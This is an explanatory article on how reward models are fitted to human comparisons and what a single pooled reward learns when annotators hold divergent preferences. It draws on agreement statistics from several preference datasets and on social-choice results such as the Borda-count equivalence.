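# Multi-Modal Human Preferences in Reward Learning

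## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and where one user is assumed

Reward learning trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and pick the one they prefer in each. Engineers fit a scoring function, the reward model, to those choices, then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is a standard stage in turning a language model into an assistant, and roboticists use it for movements that are easier to recognise than to specify.

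The annotators who make the choices do not all want the same thing. Some differ only in degree, while others fall into groups with opposite preferences. Researchers call preferences of the second kind multi-modal, after the statistical term for a distribution with several peaks. (Elsewhere in AI, "multi-modal" describes systems that combine text with images or sound.) The usual mathematics of reward learning cannot represent these groups because it treats all the choices as one person's.

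### Collecting comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses human comparisons for tasks such as scrambling an egg, where nobody knows how to write a formula for success in terms of a robot's sensor readings. In one experiment, the researchers taught the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and marked one as better, marked both as equally good, or declined to compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the data. After 900 such questions, in less than an hour, the Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. They also supplied the backflip labels themselves, so the assumption of one user was close to true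 in this case.

The assumption of a single user was less accurate for InstructGPT, the language model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built from GPT-3 at OpenAI and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to rank the model's responses. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, which produced up to 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model's training data covered some 33,000 prompts. To save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons.

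*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and automatic task verifiers as sources of labels. The fitting step is the same for all of them.

### Fitting the reward model

That step nearly always rests on the Bradley-Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it in 1952, and Bradley's interest came from taste tests, where a person can say which of two samples is better but has no scale to measure either one on. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, acknowledges, Ernst Zermelo seems to have got there first, in 1929, with chess players in place of food. In the notation of reward learning, the probability that an annotator chooses option a over option b is

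P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

where r(a) and r(b) are the two rewards. Suppose r(a) is 3 and r(b) is 2. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73. So the annotator should choose a 73% of the time, and b the other 27%.

To fit r, one looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising a loss, the negative log-likelihood:

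loss = −log P(chosen over rejected), averaged over all comparisons

When the gap is 1, a vote for a adds 0.31 to the loss and a vote for b adds 1.31. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps.

| Gap r(a) − r(b) | Probability of choosing a | Loss if the annotator chooses a | Loss if the annotator chooses b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
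| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each vote for a widens the gap and each vote for b narrows it, with unexpected votes having a stronger effect. At a gap of 1, a vote for a pulls with strength 0.27 and a vote for b with strength 0.73, so the pulls cancel exactly when a wins 73% of the votes. On a single pair, the fit therefore settles at the gap whose predicted share equals the observed share. With thousands of pairs and a neural network for r, training has to find one set of scores that matches the observed shares tolerably well across all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

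The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no probability. Comparisons can therefore identify rewards only relative to one another, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Even adding a different constant for each prompt changes no probability, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

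The unit of reward, however, is meaningful because it measures the annotator's consistency. A gap of 3 means that the annotator picks the higher-reward option about 95% of the time, and a gap near zero means that the choice is close to random. Under the formula, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues thought that people make mistakes at some constant rate even on easy questions, so they assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. This lowers the probability for a gap of 1 from 73% to about 71%, and keeps it from exceeding 95% for any gap.

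### Training the policy

The last step trains the policy, the system that acts, which is either the robot's controller or the language model. For the Hopper, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm treated the predicted reward as if the environment had supplied it. Training and labelling ran side by side, so people kept judging the robot's newest behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all their comparisons at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on endlessly.

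With language models there is usually a second term in the objective:

expected reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets its weight. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the annotators, and a policy that strays too far can exploit the reward model's weaknesses. InstructGPT's training followed this pattern. Contractors preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

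Newer methods rearrange the steps but tend to keep the same assumptions about the annotators. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study such direct methods in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, and begin by objecting that alignment is commonly framed around a single universal reward function.

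### Where the person drops out

InstructGPT's reward model r took a prompt and a response and returned a number. Forty contractors supplied the data, but the model's input did not identify which contractor had made each choice, so the same function had to fit all their choices.

Suppose 100 answers compare the same pair and 73 favour a. The fitted reward for a is then about 1 higher than for b. The answers could come from one annotator who mildly prefers a and wavers, or from 100 annotators who never waver, 73 of whom prefer a and 27 b. The loss and the fitted reward are identical in both cases. Because r cannot vary with the person, only the part of the formula that represents noise can account for the 27 dissenters.

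*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes the one-user assumption as the idea that there is a ground-truth reward function, which human preferences reflect with some noise. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare it to postulating a single user whose preferences match the population's average. When annotators disagree, however, what the fitted reward represents is more complicated than "average" suggests. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to October 2026, find that alignment still often combines differing judgments into one reward signal.

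On paper the repair is small. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and gives each type of person i a reward r_i of their own:

P(a over b, for person i) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_i(b) − r_i(a)))

With a separate reward r_i for each person, the model can treat noise as variation within one person's choices and represent differences between people as differences between their rewards. The hard part is learning every r_i from the available data.

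Bradley and Terry knew of this problem. Bradley retells an example from their 1952 paper in which two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, each comparing every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the second chose it in 7 of 10. Pooled over both judges, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, and a test on the pooled data gives a chi-square value of 1.07 on two degrees of freedom, which is no evidence of any preference. A test of whether the judges differ gives about 8.5, where 6 would be significant at the 5% level. Bradley and Terry could detect the preferences that pooling hid because they had recorded which judge made each comparison.

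Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them. They also wrote that where contractors disagree, the average preference may not be the right target.

### Two people and a banana

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use the example of a household robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit, but it is full, so adding the banana may knock something off. The top shelf holds cooked meals and has some room, and the bottom shelf holds toys and has plenty of room.

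Suppose, leaving aside the middle shelf, that Ruth wants the banana on the top shelf and Omar wants it on the bottom one. Ruth's reward for the top is 3 higher than for the bottom, and Omar's is 3 lower. If Ruth is asked the same question 100 times, each time having forgotten her last answer, she will pick the top about 95 times. The other five answers are *within-person noise*, inconsistency in one person's answers to the same question. Omar's 95 votes for the bottom shelf reflect what he actually prefers, so they are not within-person noise.

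Suppose we ask a thousand people the question and plot each person's reward gap between the top and bottom shelves. If the gaps cluster around 3 and −3, the distribution has two *modes*, and the preferences are *multi-modal*. People can also disagree when there is only one mode. For example, if everyone's gap fell between 0 and 2, with most near 1, they would still differ in how much they care. A real reward function scores far more than two shelves, so the clusters lie in a space of many dimensions, but the same idea applies.

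If the robot's designers pool Ruth's and Omar's answers and delete the names, they have 100 votes for each shelf and no record of why the votes split. The missing names are *hidden context*, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. The paper writes a person's utility as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context. The data then show only how often option a is preferred to option b, averaged over z.

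The variable z can be the annotator's identity, but it can also be the instruction the annotator was given. A dataset from the AI company Anthropic mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, and a model trained on the mixture isn't given labels to tell them apart. z can also be a single person's circumstances. Myers and colleagues mention a timid driver who drives aggressively when in a hurry, and who would appear in both the timid and the aggressive groups.

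Siththaranjan and colleagues extend the concept to noise by letting z include a random error drawn afresh for every judgment. This is mathematically tidy, but in practice it helps to treat noise separately, because restoring the names would completely explain the split between Ruth and Omar but not Ruth's five slips. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, where they say the Bradley-Terry model can handle noise that affects each answer independently but not people whose utilities diverge.

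### Two things called multi-modal

Many methods represent uncertainty about the reward with a posterior, the probability distribution over the model's parameters given the data. A posterior with several peaks is also called multi-modal, which can cause confusion with multi-modal preferences.

The posterior over one user's reward function can have several peaks because the user has answered too few questions. Suppose Ruth has answered only one, choosing the top shelf over the bottom one. She may like food kept high up, or she may only want it away from the toys, so the posterior has a peak for each explanation, even though she has a single reward function. Asking her about a low shelf with no toys on it would shrink one of the peaks. More questions would not remove the two clusters in the population, because those reflect differences between users. After ten thousand answers each, the posteriors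 for Ruth and Omar would each have one narrow peak, and those peaks would still be far apart.

Myers and colleagues distinguish the multi-modal mixture from the posterior in their notation. The mixture represents the crowd as M reward functions, each with a share α of the answers. The posterior is a distribution over what those functions and shares might be.

The two are easy to confuse. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) approximates the posterior by a Gaussian, which has a single peak, and updates it after every answer. Because of that single peak, the paper describes the method as mainly for learning one annotator's preferences. For crowds, it suggests looking at particle filters, which can follow several peaks. But a particle filter alone would not be enough. If the likelihood assumes that every label comes from the same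 reward function, more data will drive the particles towards whichever single function best fits the pooled answers, and the differences between groups will be lost. A single Gaussian could describe a divided crowd if it were a distribution over the parameters of a two-group model: the reward of the top-shelf people, the reward of the bottom-shelf people, and the share of each. (Swapping the names of the groups gives a second, equivalent peak, which can be ignored.) A method can represent both Ruth and Omar only if it allows them to have different rewards, whatever the shape of its posterior.

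## How much people disagree, and why

Learning separate rewards for Ruth and Omar is worthwhile only if real annotators differ as they do, and if those differences are larger than the day-to-day variation in one person's answers. Checking this requires answers from several people to the same question, and repeat answers from the same person. Early preference datasets mostly contain neither.

### Agreement rates

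Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group, whose labels were not used for training, agreed 77% of the time.

An agreement rate, like a split vote, can result from annotators choosing inconsistently or from real differences in their preferences. If all annotators share the same preferences and each picks the better response 84% of the time, two of them agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. They also agree 73% of the time if everyone chooses consistently but, in every pair, 84% of people prefer one response and 16% prefer the other.

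Many studies now report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. It is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For answers on a scale, researchers often use a version with quadratic weights:

κ = 1 − (observed average of (i − j)²) / (average of (i − j)² expected by chance)

Here i and j are two annotators' answers to the same item. On a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", "much better" and "slightly better" on the same side count as a disagreement of 1, and opposite ends count as a disagreement of 16.

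Ties complicate agreement rates. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human judges who compared AI-generated research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time but contradicted each other in only 10% of cases. In the other 46%, one judge had a preference and the other called a tie.

### Datasets that keep the disagreement

Anthropic's early dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons has one annotator per prompt and no record of who made which choice. Four later datasets keep more information.

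| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 189 | about 1,000 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Origin | English speakers recruited online | United States | 75 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Size | 10,000 pairs | 12,000 pairs | 27,172 sets of responses | 233,319 comparisons |
| People per item | 4 | 3 to 5 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Items per person | about 225 (mean) | about 75 (mean) | 19 (median) | 67 (median) |

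Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained and released the individual annotators' labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which were previously public only in aggregated form. MultiPref's annotators marked one response as significantly or slightly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between an annotator's two scores as that annotator's preference. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Agreement between annotators is low in both datasets, with a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

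Those percentages alone do not prove that tastes differ, because mistakes can also cause disagreement. If four annotators share one preference and each picks the better response 84% of the time, at least one will dissent on about half of all pairs. Mistakes are a less plausible explanation when one annotator significantly preferred one response and another significantly preferred the other, which happened on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

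Ordinary quality control removes much of this evidence. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, collected up to five labels per sample, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped annotators who often disagreed with others. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. (These values are for scores of single responses, so they are not comparable with the 0.39 above, which is for differences between scores.) If five people split three to two over a response, keeping only the three who agree makes a contested response look unanimous, though some of the discarded labels were surely careless.

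In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people write their own prompts and rate replies from up to four of 21 language models on a slider. A pseudonymous ID links each rating to the person's background and stated values. People rarely judged the same responses, so the researchers could not measure agreement directly and instead asked how many people a single model could satisfy. Among US participants, even the best model by this measure would be a person's favourite out of four only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Part of the shortfall may be due to the prompts rather than people's tastes, since a model can answer one person's question well and another's badly. But differences persisted when people asked nearly the same thing. One such cluster of prompts, about whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

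The Community Alignment dataset keeps a record of each annotator and has many annotators judge the same prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built it because they suspected that earlier datasets had given people too little to disagree about. For example, when a user writes about struggling with a loss, some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one. If the model produces only secular replies, annotators' choices can't reveal this difference. Across 21 models tested on everyday prompts, a set of four ordinary replies included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers told a single model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

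The lack of variety also affects training. In another experiment, an AI judge labelled responses to PRISM's prompts according to one fixed value at a time. Models fine-tuned on ordinary responses barely moved towards that value, even though a single judge had supplied all the labels. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses beat the original models in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. High agreement in an older dataset may therefore mean only that the responses were similar.

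### What annotators disagree about

To find the causes, Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 100 random diverging pairs from each of their two datasets and drew up ten categories. Three of them then independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to about 160%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
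| Style: length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | A plain list or headed sections on two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Style: taste | Two bean recipes in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
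| Refusal: capability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: two ways of refusing | Two ways of challenging a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Error | A wrong or broken answer that some annotators miss | 14% | 24% |

The three labellers agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 for choosing exactly the same set of causes. The refusal rows probably differ so much because MultiPref includes prompts that other researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers.

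Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. The table supports a weaker claim, because the labellers inferred the causes from the text of the responses and did not ask the annotators the reasons for their choices. They also labelled only pairs on which annotators disagreed, so the table cannot show whether differences in length are more common in those pairs than in pairs on which everyone agreed. Community Alignment's annotators explained their choices in 44% of comparisons, which would allow a more direct check of the causes.

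Only differences between annotators that persist across questions can form modes in the population. An annotator who likes short answers probably likes them across prompts, so a model could learn that preference. But someone who misses an error today may catch a similar one tomorrow, and someone who interprets a vague request one way may interpret the next one the other way.

Some disagreements reveal even less about people's preferences. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had three annotators sort 150 pairs from six datasets. The annotators judged that 106 of the prompts allowed several correct answers, and that in 26 of the pairs the responses paraphrased each other, so choosing between them shows almost nothing about the person who chose.

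### Direction, strength and criterion

Two people can differ in which option they want, in how much they care, or in what they think they are judging.

People differ in *direction* when they make opposite choices. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an ideal AI system. About 15% mentioned whether it should seem human. Of those, 57% wanted it to, 33% wanted it not to, and the rest had mixed feelings. One participant asked for the illusion of empathy, while another found such behaviour "very creepy". A very warm reply will therefore appeal more to one of these people and less to the other.

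People who differ in *strength* of preference favor the same option, but some favor it more than others. PRISM's participants also rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of about 15. Alignment with the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. The Bradley-Terry formula equates strength with consistency, but someone who answers more consistently than another person may just be paying closer attention.

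Differences of *criterion* are harder to spot. Truthfulness was the commonest request in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's analysis, at 49% of participants, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side presented, and some wanted facts that others find unwelcome. Suppose two annotators both pick the more truthful answer on a disputed subject. One chooses the answer that cites an expert body and the other chooses the answer that sets out three positions. On that pair they look like opponents, and on a question about the boiling point of water they agree. It would take many pairs to discover that they apply different tests. (The coding is itself a matter of judgment: two people who coded the same sample independently reached a kappa of 0.49.)

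People may judge chatbot answers by a fairly short list of criteria. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) describes 21 categories of reason for preferring one answer over another. Fifty raters looked at pairs of answers where someone else had already chosen one, and had to say why. They answered "other" only 8% of the time. The raters were guessing at other people's motives, but if their guesses are roughly right, people differ mainly in how they weigh a few dozen considerations, and a model could describe each person with a short list of weights.

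### Groups or a continuum

Those weights could cluster into distinct groups, as Ruth's and Omar's do, or spread smoothly across the population. The best evidence comes from a survey that Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran alongside their dataset. It covered 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the five Community Alignment countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, with four possible responses to each. The responses were a balanced one, two that leaned towards opposite poles of a value such as traditional versus secular, and a language model's default reply. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 on that value and averaged each person's scores.

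The averages had a single peak near the balanced position but spread widely. In every country, a substantial share of people fell clearly on each side of both main value dimensions.

This counts against two large, sharply opposed camps on those dimensions. It is weaker evidence against groups that differ less sharply, because each person's average rests on few choices. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned the two main dimensions, roughly seven each. If the score of a single choice has a standard deviation of about 0.4, an average of seven has one of about 0.15. Two equally large bell-shaped groups show separate peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, which here means more than 0.3 on a scale of length 1. Groups centred on 0.4 and 0.6 would merge into one peak. There could also be groups that differ on matters the survey did not cover, such as length or refusals.

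PRISM provides similar evidence. Its ratings of how much value alignment matters follow an almost normal curve. In the importance ratings, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found clusters of questions that each person tends to answer similarly, with values, creativity and diversity in one and factuality, fluency and helpfulness in another. Such clusters can appear even in a population with no separate groups.

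Clustering annotators does not show that they form separate groups either, because the usual algorithms return clusters whether or not there are gaps between them. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) sorts 348 annotators of English texts by their labelling habits. The best solution had three clusters, whose members called 22%, 44% and 64% of texts sexist. Its silhouette score, which approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, was 0.43, whereas cutting an even spread of points along a line into two halves gives about 0.6. For the Spanish annotators, two clusters scored best, but the researchers argued for three because one of the two included people who called anywhere from 7% to 89% of texts sexist. The clusters look more like sections of a continuum than separate groups, because they run from lenient to strict and their number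 depends on the language.

Many labels on one item would show whether opinion about that item has two peaks. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each response it studied, 31,250 annotations in all. But two peaks on each of a hundred items would not establish that there are two groups of people, because the annotators might split differently on each item. Finding groups requires following the same people across items.

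### How far demographics explain it

If age, sex or nationality explained most of the variation in preferences, engineers could assign people to groups without asking them anything. A direct test would subtract each demographic group's average and measure the share of the variation that disappears. Most of the published evidence is less direct.

In PRISM, background partly predicts what people talk about. Of the estimated links between participants' identities and the topics they raised, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel. But 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw. Model preferences also varied by region. One model fell seven places in the ranking when the researchers counted only participants from Asia, and another rose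 seven places when they counted only those from Africa. Random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings, so some of this movement is probably noise.

Preferences varied widely within every country in the 15,000-person survey, so nationality leaves much of the disagreement unexplained. Wu and Bodhwani note that a demographic label can mean different things in different surveys. They advise using such labels to define and audit a population, not to assume that its members share a standard viewpoint. For reward learning, a person's own past answers seem a safer guide to their preferences than their demographic group.

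### Whether people repeat their answers

To measure within-person noise, researchers show an annotator the same pair of responses twice. They hide the first answer, wait long enough for the annotator to forget it, and sometimes swap the order of the responses to detect a bias toward the left-hand side. If annotators share one preference and err independently, two people should agree about as often as one person agrees with their own earlier answers. Much lower agreement between people suggests that their preferences differ.

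Few studies of chatbot preferences check whether people make the same choice when asked again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare answers written with and without access to personal details from their ChatGPT history. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the comparisons again. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% for those marked "slightly better". The researchers then dropped the slight preferences from their modelling.

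With so few answers, the margin of error on the 68% is at least ten percentage points either way, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Some of the other 32% were switches to "about the same" rather than reversals. Still, 68% is no higher than the rate at which InstructGPT's contractors agreed with *each other*. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but an agreement rate between people means little unless we also know how often they repeat their own answers on the same items.

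People are more consistent in some other judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay and in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference. On a preference scale, though, a one-point shift can turn a slight preference into a tie.

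People's general principles seem to last much longer than their particular choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of PRISM's participants after two years and showed them the instructions they had written for an ideal AI system. Of these participants, 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences, although 47% edited it. Seeing their own words probably encouraged agreement, so this is a gentler test than asking them to write the instructions afresh. The same participants also talked with four models at a time, then rated and ranked them in the same sitting. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one in only 69% of trials. A single choice is therefore weak evidence about what a person wants, even when the underlying preference has not changed for years.

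## What one reward model learns from people who disagree

A reward model trained on pooled labels from annotators who disagree can learn only a single set of scores. We can calculate those scores by hand in a small example.

Suppose annotators compare three answers to the same question: one detailed, one of medium length and one concise. Sixty percent of the annotators rank detailed over medium over concise, and the other 40% rank the answers in reverse. Annotators always vote according to their ranking, and each pair comes up equally often. The longer answer in every pair therefore gets 60% of the votes.

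### Fitting one reward to a 60/40 split

The Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce those results. A 60% share means odds of 1.5 to 1. Under the model, if detailed beats medium and medium beats concise at those odds, then detailed must beat concise at 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. But the true share is still 60%, because the same people cast the winning votes in each comparison. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not a Bradley-Terry model.

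The fit therefore compromises. By symmetry the medium answer sits halfway, so the rewards are r, 0 and −r, and the loss is lowest where

1/(1 + exp(−r)) + 1/(1 + exp(−2r)) = 0.6 + 0.6

The left side contains the detailed answer's predicted shares against the medium and concise answers, and the right side contains its actual shares. The solution is r ≈ 0.27, which gives rewards of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27.

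| Choice | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed over medium | always | never | 60% | 57% |
| Medium over concise | always | never | 60% | 57% |
| Detailed over concise | always | never | 60% | 63% |

People are firmly split over answer length, but the model represents them as all sharing a weak preference for longer answers. If it has to name the winner of each pair, it always picks the majority's choice, so it is wrong about every choice the minority makes.

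The problem is hard to detect from the loss, which is 0.675 per comparison, compared with 0.673 for a model that predicts the true 60% every time and 0.693 for guessing. A model given each annotator's group could bring the loss close to zero, but collecting another million anonymous labels would leave r at 0.27.

In this example r measures only the size of the majority. With a 90/10 split it rises to about 1.6, although nobody's preferences have become stronger. At 50/50 all three rewards are zero, as they would be if nobody cared about length.

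A small reward gap can still have a large effect on the policy. Under the usual training objective, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If the three answers start out equally likely and τ is 1, the policy gives the detailed answer 43% of the time and the concise one 25%. Lowering τ to 0.1 changes those shares to 93% and less than 1%.

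Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects discard the minority even earlier, by reducing the labels on each pair to a majority verdict before fitting. The longer answer would then win every comparison, and the preferences of the 40% would be missing from the data.

### The Borda count

The equation for r is one case of a general rule that when the loss is at its minimum, each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. The detailed answer's predicted shares of 57% and 63% are both wrong, but they average 60%. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to Zermelo's work on chess, where the fitted ratings exactly predict each player's total score.

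Siththaranjan and colleagues use the rule to describe what reward learning does with hidden context. They define an option's Borda count as its average probability of winning against the other options:

BC(a) = average of P(a over b) across the other options b

They prove that the fitted reward ranks options by this number, so r(a) > r(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b). The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who in the 18th century proposed a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. With 100 annotators, the detailed answer would score 120 points, the medium one 100 and the concise one 80.

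To prove this, we can count each option as drawing with itself, which does not change the order. An option with reward t then has a predicted average win rate f(t) against all the options in the set, where f increases with t and is the same for every option. The fit gives each option the reward at which f equals its actual win rate, so an option with a higher win rate has a higher reward.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, evenly spread over the pairs, and a separate, freely adjustable score for each option. A neural network cannot adjust each score separately, because changing its weights to raise one response's score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that, when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, the fitted reward can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator prefers the same one. A real reward model's ranking therefore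 tends towards the one given by the Borda count, but is not guaranteed to match it.

### Votes and average utility

The pooled reward does not always rank options by their average utility, meaning how much people value them on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that uses customer feedback to train a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

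Suppose that 20% of the customers have low incomes and gain 10 units of utility from the information, while each of the others loses 1 unit by reading it. The average utility of mentioning the grant is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention it. In a vote, however, customers would reject mentioning it by 80% to 20%.

A single reward model can rank options in the wrong order even when every majority favours the option with the higher average value. In another example from the same paper, option a is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, option b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and option c is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. Option a beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, and b beats c with 90%. But b wins 65% of its comparisons overall and a wins only 60%, so the fitted model ranks b first.

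If the designers leave option c out of the data, a comes first instead of b. If they add several paraphrases of c, which language models readily produce, b's lead grows. Shirali and colleagues construct a case where raising a third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with infinitely many comparisons. They show that direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, has the same weakness.

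The Borda count also tends to favour compromises. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups who want summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The pooled fit ranks the medium summary first, although it has the lowest average. The medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons if people's choices are as noisy as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, but 67% if everyone always picks the summary they prefer.

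Some designers may prefer a compromise that few people strongly dislike. Average utility also has a drawback, since a small group with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous. But a designer who pools the labels is using the Borda count, whether or not they meant to.

### When comparisons reveal the average

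Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the pooled ranking matches average utility under one condition. Each person's utility for an option can be written as the population average plus a deviation. These deviations must be independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option, as they would if people shared the same tastes and made random slips. (The theorem also requires that small differences between deviations be possible, which holds for ordinary bell-shaped noise.) In that case, no option has a minority that favors it especially strongly, and the option with the higher average utility wins more comparisons.

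The 60/40 example breaks this condition. Anyone who likes the detailed answer more than average likes the concise one less than average, so the deviations are not independent. The pooled ranking may still be right, but we can't tell from the labels. Suppose the majority's utilities for the detailed, medium and concise answers are 1, 0 and −1. If the minority's are −1, 0 and 1, the detailed answer has the highest average, at 0.2. If the minority cares twice as much, with utilities of −2, 0 and 2, the labels are exactly the same, but the concise answer now has the highest average, also at 0.2.

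Siththaranjan and colleagues prove their general theorem with an even smaller pair of populations. Option a is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In the second, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. In both populations, half the people choose b over a. An algorithm given only these comparisons must therefore return the same ranking for both populations, whatever its network size or loss function, and that ranking is wrong for at least one of them.

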